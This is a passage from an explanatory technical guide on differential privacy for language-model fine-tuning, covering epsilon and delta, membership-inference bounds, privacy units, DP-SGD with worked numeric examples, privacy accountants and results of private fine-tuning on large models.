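For the ferry engineer, $S$ could be the set of models that would say a retired ferry engineer drinks more than he told his GP. Suppose that training without his note produces such a model once in 10,000 runs. Ignoring δ, training with his note can produce one at most 2.7 times in 10,000 runs at ε = 1, but up to 2,981 times at ε = 8.

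A procedure with no randomness can satisfy the definition only by ignoring the records. Otherwise, changing one record could change the output, which would take the new output's probability from 0 to 1. The blog post *Differential privacy in (a bit) more detail* illustrates the use of randomness with a survey about illegal drugs. Each person secretly flips a coin. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. A drug user then answers "yes" 75% of the time and anyone else 25% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1.

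A "yes" proves little about the person who gave it, but the survey can still be used to estimate how many people use drugs. Of 1,000 answers, about 500 are random, and about 250 of those are "yes". If 400 people answer "yes" in total, about 150 of the 500 truthful answers are "yes", so roughly 30% of the population uses drugs.

### From epsilon to an attacker's certainty

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a particular patient is in the training data. By Bayes' rule, seeing the output $O$ multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of the probabilities of $O$ with and without the patient. When δ is zero, that ratio is at most $e^\varepsilon$:

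$$\frac{\Pr[\text{in} \mid O]}{\Pr[\text{out} \mid O]} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \frac{\Pr[\text{in}]}{\Pr[\text{out}]}$$

An attacker who starts at 50% can therefore end at no more than $e^\varepsilon/(1+e^\varepsilon)$, which is about 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8. The bound holds even for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and has unlimited computing power.

For many patients, 50% is a high initial suspicion. An attacker who starts at 1% can reach at most 2.7% at ε = 1, 6.9% at ε = 2 and 96.8% at ε = 8. The owner of the records can also use the formula to calculate ε from a limit on the attacker's suspicion. If a suspicion of 1% must never rise above 10%, the odds can grow from 1/99 to at most 1/9, a factor of 11, so ε can be at most ln 11 ≈ 2.4.

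The definition also limits membership inference attacks, which try to tell whether a given record was in the training data. Let $S$ be the set of models for which the attacker answers "in". The probability of that answer is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the patient is in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if not, so

$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

With a false alarm rate of 1%, an attack can detect a patient who is in the data at most 2.7% of the time at ε = 1 and 7.4% at ε = 2. At ε = 8 this first limit is 29.8, which has no effect because a rate can't exceed 1. Applying the definition to the answer "out" gives a second limit, but at ε = 8 it still allows a detection rate of 99.97%. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues, 2025) explains that the two limits together are equivalent to the definition.

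### Why ε = 8 looks almost empty

Some procedures with ε = 8 provide almost no protection. If each person in the drug survey told the truth with a probability of about 99.97% and lied otherwise, the survey would have ε = 8.

Private training instead adds Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve, and this leaks much less at the same ε. Gomez, Kulynych and Kaissis (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, argue that a single pair of ε and δ can suggest accurate attacks that don't exist for most practical methods. They recommend reporting a different number, μ. It compares the attacker's task with telling apart two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are μ apart. The best possible attack then has

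$$\mathrm{TPR} = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{FPR}) + \mu\big)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve. The table shows what this means for Gaussian noise that only just satisfies each ε at δ = 10⁻⁵.

| ε | μ | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, limit from ε | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 7.4% | 3.4% |
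| 8 | 1.66 | 99.97% | 25% |

The gap arises because ε describes nearly the most revealing output possible. With μ = 1.66, a typical output is about four times as likely with the patient's data as without it. The ratio reaches $e^8 \approx 2981$ in about one run in 28,000.

A detection rate of 25% is still uncomfortable, but it assumes an attacker who knows all the other records. Real attackers know less, and the calculated ε is often higher than the true one because the method for adding up privacy loss is imprecise. Measured leakage is therefore usually far lower than ε = 8 would allow. However, a better attack might find more leakage, so these measurements are less reliable than a proof.

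### What delta allows

A hospital that picked one of its $n$ patients at random and published that patient's whole file would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n. δ must be well below 1/n to rule this out. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest $1/n^{1.1}$, which is about 3 in a million for 100,000 patients.

Gaussian noise does not risk publishing a whole file. Large privacy losses are possible but unlikely, and δ determines how much of that unlikely tail ε leaves out. The same procedure therefore satisfies many pairs of ε and δ. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, give an example in which one noise level corresponds both to ε = 1.45 with δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 with δ = 10⁻²⁰. A low ε may just reflect a large δ, so two values of ε are comparable only at the same δ.

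### Adding, removing or replacing a person

The definition above uses add-or-remove adjacency, in which one dataset has an extra person. Under replace-one adjacency, the datasets have the same number of people but differ in one person's data. Replace-one adjacency fits an attacker who already knows the engineer was a patient, perhaps from seeing the ambulance, and wants to learn what his note contains.

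Replacing a person amounts to removing one and adding another, so a procedure with ε = 1 under add-or-remove adjacency has an ε of up to 2 under replace-one adjacency. A reported ε of 1 is therefore about twice as strong a guarantee if it refers to replace-one adjacency. Comparing published values of ε often requires knowing which definition each one uses.

### Why repeated releases cost more but synthetic records don't

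If a hospital makes two releases from the same records, each with independent noise and each satisfying ε, the probabilities multiply. The factor becomes $e^\varepsilon \cdot e^\varepsilon = e^{2\varepsilon}$, so the pair satisfies 2ε. This property is called composition, and it is why people speak of a "privacy budget". Ten analyses at ε = 0.1, for example, use up a budget of 1. Composition also applies across organisations, so if a hospital and an insurer each train a model on data about the same patient at ε = 2, that patient's total is 4, even if neither knows about the other.

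For long sequences, simple addition is too pessimistic, because the privacy losses rarely all point the same way. For $k$ releases at ε each, a tighter theorem gives a total of

$$\varepsilon_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{2k \ln(1/\delta')}\;\varepsilon + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon} - 1)$$

in exchange for a small extra allowance δ′. A thousand releases at ε = 0.01 add up to 10 by simple addition, but to only 1.6 by this formula with δ′ = 10⁻⁵. Training a model takes many small steps that each use the records, so private training would be hopeless without such results. If two releases use separate groups of patients, nothing adds up, and each patient has only the ε of the release that used their data.

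Generating synthetic records from a private model keeps the same ε and δ because it doesn't use the real records again. This is called the post-processing property. To see why it holds, let $g$ be any computation on the output of $M$. The result $g(M(D))$ is in a set $T$ exactly when $M(D)$ is in the set of outputs that $g$ sends to $T$. The definition covers every set of outputs of $M$, including this one, so the same ε and δ apply to $g(M(D))$.

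In private fine-tuning, the output of $M$ is the trained weights, and $g$ can be the program that samples text from them. The guarantee is therefore the same for ten synthetic notes as for ten million, because even someone with unlimited samples would learn only the model's distribution, which is a function of the weights.

The exemption no longer applies once someone uses the real records again. A filter that discards synthetic notes because they look unlike real ones, as Alomari's did, needs its own share of the privacy budget. So does a similarity score that a vendor computes against the originals and shows to customers. Private inference also uses budget as it generates text, because it prompts a model with real records.

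### What counts as one item

Differential privacy hides whatever distinguishes two neighbouring datasets, and the owner of the records decides what that is. This privacy unit could be a note, a patient, a user account or a whole hospital. Near and Darais consider the choice of unit in many ways more important to real-world privacy than ε.

Suppose a patient has five notes in a dataset whose guarantee is ε = 2 per note. Removing her notes one at a time produces a chain of neighbouring datasets, and each step can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^2 \approx 7.4$. Removing all five can change it by up to $(e^2)^5 = e^{10} \approx 22{,}000$, so the bound for the patient is ε = 10. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that a particular note is in the data could become 88% certain. If the attacker starts out 50% certain that the patient is in the data, that could rise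 to 99.995%.

The δ grows even faster, because each step multiplies the allowances from earlier steps:

$$\delta_{\text{patient}} = \delta\,(1 + e^{2} + e^{4} + e^{6} + e^{8}) \approx 3447\,\delta$$

A δ of one in a million per note becomes about 0.3% for a patient with five notes. Researchers call this calculation group privacy. It describes the worst case, and five notes about unrelated complaints would probably leak less. Five notes that all repeat the same address come closer to the worst case.

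To give this patient ε = 2 in total, the hospital could train with ε = 0.4 per note. Ponomareva and colleagues suggest dividing δ by five as well, but her δ would still be 2.6 times the target. The hospital also has to cap the number of notes per patient, or the patient with the most notes would determine the noise for everyone. A low cap discards data, mostly from people who are often ill. Other training methods treat all of a patient's notes as a single contribution.

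The reported ε may apply to only a few people. Ted's *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?* describes a hypothetical dataset of hospital visits where the same procedure gives ε = 21 per patient, ε = 7 per visit, and ε = 2 per diagnosis. Three quarters of the patients have only one visit, so their ε is 7. Reporting all of these figures is more informative than reporting any one of them, but the patients with the weakest protection are those who visit most often, and they are likely to be the sickest.

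Leaving out the unit can mislead even careful readers. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66, which looks like very strong protection. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* explains that the figure covered only whether a user had travelled between two particular areas in a particular week. The original paper did not state this explicitly, and Google's researchers published a clarification after others pointed it out. Someone who commutes every day for a year gets much less protection than 0.66 suggests.

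Companies and cities often use the account as the unit because they have account numbers. If the tenant has two accounts, an ε of 1 per account becomes 2 for her. If a household shares one account, a single ε covers all its members. This may be desirable when the statistics are about families, and *Lowering the cost of anonymization* suggests protecting whole households in that case.

A whole hospital can be the unit if several hospitals pool their notes and each wants to hide its entire contribution. However, few projects could recruit enough hospitals, because private fine-tuning typically needs at least tens of thousands of units. Ponomareva and colleagues, who give that figure, recommend protecting all of a user's data, or a larger unit, whenever possible.

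### Text about several people

Even a patient-level guarantee assumes that each fact belongs to one patient, but free text often includes facts about other people. The engineer's note mentions his brother's death, and the tenant's request describes her son's ventilator and her dispute with the landlord.

If a person appears in only one record, the guarantee for that record covers them too, because removing the record removes everything it reveals about them. A neighbour whom one tenant names in one request is therefore as well protected as the tenant. When several people write about the same person, the ε values add up. Suppose three siblings tell their doctors at a hospital that their mother has Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder. At ε = 2 per patient, the bound for the mother's diagnosis is 6, even if she has never been to that hospital. If 40 tenants complain about the same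 neighbour, at ε = 2 per tenant, his bound is 80, which gives him practically no protection.

For emails, the sender and recipient fields partly solve this. The data owner can assign each email to everyone listed on it, then select emails so that nobody appears in more than a fixed number. A doctor's note doesn't list the people it mentions. To make that list, software would have to find every name and every phrase like 'his late brother', then work out which of them refer to the same person. This is at least as hard as the de-identification that differential privacy was supposed to avoid. In practice, an organisation can usually promise protection per patient number or account number, but not strictly per person.

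### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy allows a model to learn facts about a population, and the model would be useless without them. If many of the hospital's notes show that a blood pressure drug causes a cough, a private model can learn this. An insurer who knows that the engineer takes the drug can then infer that he probably coughs. The insurer could have inferred this just as well if the hospital had left his note out of the training data, so it doesn't count as a leak from his data.

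*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy (2022)* defines the privacy question as how much more an attacker learns from a release than they would have if the person's information had been scrubbed from the data first. In *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data*, Pilgram, Dankar and colleagues (2025) report that a panel of 13 privacy experts took a similar view. The panel added that harm to people outside the dataset, such as everyone who shares a diagnosis, calls for a broader ethical framework.

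The guarantee also doesn't stop a model from learning identifiers that many records share. If 5,000 patients' notes contain the ward's telephone number, deleting one patient's notes changes almost nothing, so the model can still learn the number. It can also learn the name of a surgeon who signs 3,000 notes, because the guarantee covers each patient, not each surgeon. For this reason, Ponomareva and colleagues recommend removing names and numbers as well as possible before private training. Nor does differential privacy protect the original files on the hospital's computers from theft.

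### Which values count as strong

Near and Darais and Ponomareva and colleagues agree most clearly that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection, though Near and Darais say this holds in most cases rather than all. Near and Darais note that many real deployments use values between 1 and 20, where the evidence is mixed, and they treat the right choice as an open question. Ponomareva and colleagues consider values up to 10 reasonable, preferably with tests against real attacks, and regard anything higher as close to meaningless on its own. Their ranges apply when the unit is a user and adjacency is add-or-remove. A setting of ε = 2 per note would therefore not qualify as reasonable for a patient with six notes, because it guarantees only ε = 12 for the patient.

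The deployments on Ted's list show how far practice varies:

| Deployment | ε | What the ε covers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's map of US broadband coverage | 0.2 | one user |
| Wikipedia page views since February 2023 | 0.72 | one user's views in one day |
| Israel's synthetic records of births in 2014 | 9.98 | one birth |
| Synthetic records of human trafficking victims | 12 | one victim |
| Apple's collection of newly typed words | 16 | one user's data for one day |
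| LinkedIn's audience statistics | 34.9 | one user, per month and per analyst |

Ranking these by ε would be a mistake because their privacy units differ. Apple also adds noise on each phone before collecting any data, so users don't have to trust Apple with the raw data.

Experts also disagree about what a high ε means. Pilgram and colleagues' panel agreed that ε is not an adequate measure of disclosure risk unless it is close to zero, and that private synthetic data needs the same tests as any other synthetic data. Ted defends large budgets, arguing that organisations rarely respond to a high ε by withholding the data. They tend to use methods like de-identification instead, which offer no mathematical limit and which researchers keep breaking. These positions are compatible, since private training at ε = 8 can be much safer than ordinary training even if 8 is a poor measure of how safe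 it is.

Setting a universal threshold would also mean deciding how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in risk, which depends on the records and the model's purpose. A leaked HIV diagnosis usually does more harm than a leaked heating complaint, and a model that might prevent deaths justifies more risk than one that saves typing. When NIST finalised its guidelines in March 2025, it still named the lack of standards as an obstacle to using differential privacy. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard (2025)* wanted a label that gives much more than ε, including δ, the privacy unit, the method and the results of attacks.

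## How does DP-SGD fine-tune a language model, step by step?

*Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which limits each record's influence during training. It changes only a few lines of the usual procedure. A hospital could instead train a model in the ordinary way and add noise to the finished weights, but this would protect patients only at the expense of the model, because for a neural network there is usually no useful limit on how far one patient's note can move the weights. Noise large enough to cover the worst case would destroy what the model had learned.

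Abadi and colleagues trained small image classifiers. Their handwritten-digit classifier reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 and 95% at ε = 2, compared with 98.3% without privacy. The steps have hardly changed since then. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) uses them to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### An ordinary training step

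Ordinary fine-tuning repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of notes, say 1,000 of them, and computes the loss of each one, which is high if the model gave low probabilities to the note's tokens. It then computes the gradient of this loss. This is a list with one number for each trained weight, and each number gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Moving the weights a small distance in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss:

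$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \cdot \frac{1}{B} \sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for note $i$, $B$ is the number of notes in the batch, and the learning rate η sets how far the weights move. A note that the model predicts poorly, perhaps because it contains a phone number, tends to have a long gradient. The formula doesn't limit the length of $g_i$, so a single note can move the weights a long way.

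### The private version

DP-SGD replaces this step with six lines. The dataset has $n$ records, and $\lVert g \rVert$ is the length of a gradient $g$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

1. Include each record in the batch with probability $q = B/n$, independently of the others.
2. Compute a separate gradient $g_i$ for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a length of at most $C$: $\bar g_i = g_i \cdot \min(1, C/\lVert g_i \rVert)$.
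4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry of the sum.
6. Divide by $B$ and update the weights with the result.

The cap $C$ is the clipping norm, and σ is the noise multiplier.

Because of line 1, the engineer's note plays no part in most steps, and an attacker doesn't know which steps used it. This greatly reduces the privacy loss from each step. With 50,000 records and $q = 0.02$, the batch size averages 1,000 and usually falls between 940 and 1,060. Line 6 still divides by exactly 1,000, because the true count would depend slightly on whether the engineer's note was included. Many training programs instead shuffle the records and take them in order, which the usual calculation of ε doesn't cover.

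Clipping requires the separate gradients computed in line 2, although computing them provides no privacy by itself. Ordinary software computes only the total gradient of a batch, so getting the separate gradients takes extra time or memory.

Lines 3 and 4 together ensure that adding or removing the engineer's note changes the sum by at most $C$, however strange the note is. Line 5 then hides a change of that size under random noise. Line 6 doesn't use the records again, so it is post-processing and causes no further privacy loss.

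The same reasoning applies to other ways of computing updates from gradients. Most language models are trained with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. *Deep Learning with Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Bu, Dong and colleagues, 2019) points out that a private version of Adam has the same ε as private gradient descent, because the averages depend on the records only through gradients that already contain noise. For the same reason, the guarantee holds even if an attacker sees the weights after every step.

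DP-SGD protects whatever it clips as one item. If a patient has five notes and the program clips each one's gradient separately, removing her can change the sum by up to $5C$. To protect all her notes together, the program has to sample patients instead of notes, combine each patient's notes into one gradient and clip that gradient once. Zhao and colleagues faced the same choice with a model that writes several answers to each confidential training problem and learns from the ones that pass a check. Clipping each answer's gradient separately would have let one problem change the sum by up to $C$ times the number of answers, so they combined each problem's answers into one gradient before clipping.

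### One step by hand

Suppose a model has only two trained weights, the batch contains three records, and $C = 1$.

| Record | Gradient | Length | Clipped gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ferry engineer's note | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| A second patient's note | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| A third patient's note | (0, −2) | 2 | (0, −1) |
| Sum | (3.3, 2.4) | | (0.9, 0.2) |

With σ = 1, the program draws two random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. If they are −0.7 and 0.4, the noisy sum is (0.2, 0.6). Dividing by 3 gives (0.067, 0.2), and with a learning rate of 0.1 the two weights fall by about 0.007 and 0.02.

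Without the engineer's note, the clipped sum would have been (0.3, −0.6), which is exactly 1 away from (0.9, 0.2). The same noisy sum could still have come out, if the noise had been (−0.1, 1.2). The probability density of Gaussian noise $z$ is proportional to $e^{-\lVert z \rVert^2 / 2}$ at σ = 1, so the two explanations compare as follows:

$$\frac{e^{-(0.7^2 + 0.4^2)/2}}{e^{-(0.1^2 + 1.2^2)/2}} = e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$$

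The result is 1.5 times as likely with the engineer's note as without it. An attacker who knew the other two gradients and was 50% sure that the note was in the batch would become 60% sure after seeing the result. The exponent, 0.4, is the privacy loss of this outcome.

Non-private training often clips gradients too, but only after averaging them, which would not have protected the engineer. The average of the three original gradients is (1.1, 0.8), which clips to (0.81, 0.59). Without his note, the total divided by 3 is (0.1, −0.53), which needs no clipping. Removing his note therefore moves the result by 1.33, four times the limit of $C/B = 1/3$ set by clipping each record's gradient.

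Clipping also changes the direction of the update. In the example, the sum turns by about 23 degrees because clipping shrinks the engineer's gradient to a fifth of its length and leaves the second patient's unchanged. The records the model predicts worst lose the most influence, and these may include a record of the rare drug reaction that a researcher is looking for.

A higher $C$ reduces the distortion from clipping but adds more noise, because the noise is proportional to $C$. Abadi and colleagues suggest setting $C$ to the median length of the unclipped gradients during training. The choice of $C$ doesn't affect ε, because a record's largest possible influence and the noise that hides it both scale with $C$. If nearly every gradient is longer than $C$, the choice also has little effect on the quality of training, because halving $C$ halves both the useful part of the update and the noise,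 and doubling the learning rate restores both.

### Why the batch has to be large

Real models have millions of trained weights, and every one of them receives noise. For $d$ weights, the noise vector in the sum has a length of about $\sigma C \sqrt{d}$, so its length in the averaged update is about

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B}$$

With σ = C = 1 and ten million trained weights, the noise in the averaged gradient has a length of about 3.2 for a batch of 1,000 records and 0.2 for a batch of 16,000. The average of the clipped gradients has a length of at most 1, and usually less, because gradients from different records point in different directions.

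Training can still make progress when the noise is three times as long as the signal, because the noise is spread over ten million directions. Along any single direction, including the useful one, its standard deviation is only $\sigma C / B = 0.001$. If the useful part of the updates keeps pointing roughly the same way, its total also grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the noise partly cancels and grows only with the square root of that number. But the noise still moves the weights at random in all the other directions, and some of those affect what the model writes.

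The formula also shows why training fewer weights helps. *Protecting users with differentially private synthetic training data* (Kurakin and Ponomareva, 2024) describes experiments at Google that used LoRA on a language model with about 8 billion weights. LoRA leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, which here had about 20 million weights in total. That is 400 times fewer than in the full model, so for the same $C$, σ and batch size the noise vector is 20 times shorter.

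### What random sampling is worth

Suppose an attacker knows that the engineer's note was in a particular batch. With σ = 1, the attacker must distinguish two bell curves of standard deviation 1 whose centres are 1 apart, so μ = 1. At δ = 10⁻⁵, this single step has an ε of about 4.4. Over successive steps like this, the values of μ² add up. If the note were in all 1,000 steps of a training run, μ would be $\sqrt{1000} \approx 32$ and ε would exceed 600.

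With $q = 0.02$, the note is in about 20 of the 1,000 steps. If the attacker knew which 20, μ would be $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$ and ε about 28. Not knowing lowers μ to 0.83 and ε to roughly 3.5, so most of the protection in such a run comes from the attacker's uncertainty about which steps used the note.

In the example with three records, the noisy sum was 1.5 times as likely with the engineer's note in the batch as without it. But if the note is in the dataset, it is in the batch only 2% of the time, so its presence in the dataset makes that sum only $0.98 + 0.02 \times 1.5 = 1.01$ times as likely.

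The value of μ follows from the same calculation. Let $r$ be the likelihood ratio for a step whose batch includes the note, which was 1.5 in the example. Having the note in the dataset multiplies the likelihood of the step's output by $1 + q(r - 1)$, and the logarithm of this is about $q(r-1)$ when $q$ is small. For a dataset without the note, $r$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$. The privacy loss of one step then has a variance of $q^2(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1)$, and over $T$ steps the variances add up:

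$$\mu^2 = q^2\, T \left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right), \qquad \mu = q\sqrt{T\left(e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1\right)}$$

The privacy loss of the whole run is a sum of many small random terms, so it roughly follows a bell curve. Detecting whether a record was used is therefore about as hard as telling which of two bell curves, centered μ apart, produced a single draw. Bu and colleagues proved that this approximation becomes exact in the limit of many steps and rare sampling. Because $q$ is squared in the first formula, sampling each record half as often cuts the privacy loss of a step to a quarter. Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019), in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*, attribute the method's unexpected power to this squared dependence.

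### Adding up a thousand steps

Take a hospital with 50,000 records that trains for 1,000 steps with batches of 1,000 and σ = 1. Then $q = 0.02$ and

$$\mu = 0.02 \times \sqrt{1000 \times (e - 1)} \approx 0.02 \times 41.5 \approx 0.83$$

To convert μ into ε, one looks for the ε that gives the chosen δ in this formula, where Φ is again the cumulative distribution function of the standard bell curve:

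$$\delta = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu} + \frac{\mu}{2}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\, \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu} - \frac{\mu}{2}\right)$$

For δ = 10⁻⁵, ε is about 3.5. The best attack with a false alarm rate of 1% would have about a 7% chance of detecting a patient who is in the data.

This approximation is useful for planning, but a hospital should not promise its patients an ε of 3.5 based on it. *Numerical Composition of Differential Privacy* (Gopi, Lee and Wutschitz, 2021) shows that the approximation can give an ε well below the true one, because rare steps with a large privacy loss give the true distribution a heavier tail than a bell curve. Real runs use a privacy accountant, software that computes a proven upper limit on ε.

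Privacy accountants have improved a great deal, and each improvement lowers the ε reported for the same training run. Abadi and colleagues gave the example of 10,000 steps with $q = 0.01$, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general composition theorem of the time, which uses only the ε and δ of each step and not the fact that the noise is Gaussian, gave an ε of 9.34. Their moments accountant gave 1.26.

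The moments accountant follows averages of powers of the likelihood ratio. Let $R$ be the ratio for one step, with random sampling taken into account. For a chosen order α, one computes

$$D_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln E\!\left[R^{\alpha}\right]$$

where the average is over outputs of a run without the record. This quantity is the Rényi divergence, and its great convenience is that the values for successive steps simply add up. Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, made it the basis of a privacy definition of its own, and the later paper by Mironov and colleagues gave a reliable way to compute it for DP-SGD.

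For the hospital's run, order 5 gives $E[R^5] \approx 1.0083$, so $D_5 \approx 0.0021$ for one step and 2.07 for 1,000 steps. The conversion to ordinary differential privacy is

$$\varepsilon = T D_\alpha + \ln\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right) - \frac{\ln(\delta \alpha)}{\alpha - 1}$$

which adds about 2.25 and gives ε ≈ 4.3. Every order gives a valid limit, so the accountant tries many and keeps the lowest. Among whole numbers, 5 is the best here.

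The Rényi method doesn't understate ε, but it somewhat overstates it, because each order reduces the distribution of privacy losses to a single average. Newer accountants keep the full distribution. They divide the possible privacy losses of one step into a fine grid and store the probability of each. The distribution of a sum of independent losses is the convolution of their distributions, and the fast Fourier transform quickly computes this convolution for a thousand steps. Gopi and colleagues obtained upper and lower limits on ε that nearly coincide. For the hospital's run, the exact ε is about 3.9, between the approximation's 3.5 and the Rényi method's 4.3.

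The difference can be larger. For a run of 100,000 steps with σ = 0.4, *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (2024) gives an upper limit on ε of 3 from privacy loss distributions and 4.71 from the Rényi method. A developer who has promised a fixed ε can use the tighter result to add less noise. *JAX-Privacy* (McKenna, Andrew and colleagues, 2026), which describes Google's software for private training, therefore calls tighter accounting a source of "free" utility. According to Gopi and colleagues, lowering the proven ε from 2 to 1 lets the developer train about four times as long on the same privacy budget.

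Accountants that keep the full distribution do not always give the smallest ε. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, studied fixed-size batches under replace-one adjacency, where swapping one record for another can change the sum by $2C$. An improved Rényi method gave a smaller ε there in many settings, especially for long runs. A full-distribution method must use one worst case that covers every possible ε, while the Rényi method can use a different worst case for each order. Both methods give valid upper bounds on ε, so a developer can compute both and report the lower one.

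### What raises and lowers epsilon

The approximation is accurate enough to show how the settings trade off. Each row of the table makes the described change to the hospital's run and keeps δ at 10⁻⁵.

| Run | μ | ε (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 records, batches of 1,000, 1,000 steps, σ = 1 | 0.83 | 3.5 |
| σ = 2 | 0.34 | 1.3 |
| 4,000 steps | 1.66 | 8.0 |
| 100,000 records | 0.41 | 1.6 |
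| 100,000 records and 2,000 steps | 0.59 | 2.4 |
| Batches of 2,000 | 1.66 | 8.0 |
| Batches of 2,000 and σ = 2 | 0.67 | 2.8 |

Doubling σ cuts ε by more than half, because $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$ falls from 1.72 to 0.28. Training four times as long doubles μ and raises ε from 3.5 to 8.0. Doubling the number of records halves μ, because each record is then in half as many batches. If the hospital also doubles the number of steps, so that it uses each record as often as before, ε still falls to 2.4.

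The last two rows show why private training uses large batches even though they include each record more often. A batch of 2,000 at σ = 1 halves the noise in the averaged update but weakens privacy as much as training for 4,000 steps. Doubling σ as well returns the noise to its original level with an ε of 2.8 instead of 3.5, so the larger batch gives better privacy for the same amount of noise. But it takes twice as much computation, and further increases help less and less. At this noise level, ε stays above about 2.6 however large the batch.

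This limit follows from the formula for μ. Since $e^{1/\sigma^2} - 1$ is always greater than $1/\sigma^2$, the noise in the averaged update satisfies

$$\frac{\sigma C \sqrt{d}}{B} > \frac{C\sqrt{dT}}{n\mu}$$

The right-hand side no longer contains the batch size, so once batches are large, a developer can reduce the noise further only by training fewer weights, taking fewer steps, accepting a higher ε or finding more records. For the hospital's run with ten million trained weights, the limit is 2.4, compared with 3.2 with batches of 1,000.

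Extra records are the most valuable of these. A hospital with 800,000 records could use batches of 16,000 and leave $q$, σ and the number of steps unchanged. Its ε would be the same as that of the hospital with 50,000 records, but the noise in its updates would be 0.2 instead of 3.2. If the smaller hospital tried batches of 16,000 at σ = 1, it would use up its privacy budget within a few steps.

Developers usually choose ε, δ, the batch size and the number of steps first, then use the accountant to find the smallest σ that meets the privacy guarantee. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) does this when fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters on 14,732 dialogues to summarise dialogues. It sets ε = 4 and δ = 0.00002, with one dialogue as the privacy unit, and uses a clipping norm of 0.001, which probably clips nearly every gradient.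 Each batch contains 1,024 dialogues, so three passes over the data take only about 43 updates.

The developer has to fix the number of steps in advance because σ depends on it. The software will not run more than the planned number, since extra steps would break the privacy guarantee. A developer who stops early has added more noise than necessary. In the tutorial, word overlap with the reference summaries, scored from 0 to 1, rose from 0.34 before fine-tuning to 0.49 with DP-SGD and 0.51 with ordinary fine-tuning.

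## How is private fine-tuning made to work on models with billions of parameters?

Before 2021, many researchers expected DP-SGD to severely degrade large language models, because the total magnitude of its noise grows with the square root of the number of trained weights. A model with 1.5 billion weights would receive ten times as much noise as one with 15 million, and was expected to learn correspondingly less. Early experiments were consistent with this view. One team that privately fine-tuned BERT, an early Google language model, reported results only for an ε of about 100 or more.

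Two papers from October 2021 changed private fine-tuning. Both started from models pretrained on public text. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues) usually trained every weight of the model, while *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Yu, Naik and colleagues) trained small additions such as LoRA matrices.

| Model and task | Source | ε | Private | Not private |
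|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large: does one sentence follow from another? (accuracy, %) | Yu and colleagues | 6.7 | 87.8 | 90.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large: is a film review positive? (accuracy, %) | Yu and colleagues | 6.7 | 95.3 | 96.4 |
| GPT-2, smallest version: describe a restaurant from a list of facts (word overlap, 0–100) | Li and colleagues | 3 | 61.5 | 69.5 |
| The same | Li and colleagues | 8 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
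| GPT-2, largest version: describe facts from Wikipedia tables (word overlap, 0–100) | Yu and colleagues | 6.8 | 43.8 | 48.1 |
| DialoGPT: reply in a chat (human rating, 1–5) | Li and colleagues | 8 | 3.09 | 3.26 |

The restaurant dataset has about 42,000 training examples, so these results did not depend on an enormous dataset. But restaurant descriptions are much more formulaic than discharge notes.

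Private training also lowered the scores of larger models less, although the noise formula suggests the opposite. On the Wikipedia task, the 345-million-weight GPT-2 lost 5.1 points and the 1.5-billion-weight version lost 4.3.

### Why the noise does less harm than expected

Private fine-tuning works largely because the models are pretrained. Li and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 on the restaurant task from random starting weights. Without privacy, this model scored 65.7, only about four points below the pretrained one. At ε = 8, it scored 24.2, compared with 63.2 for the pretrained model. A pretrained model can already write English, so it needs only a modest adjustment, which a few noisy updates can provide.

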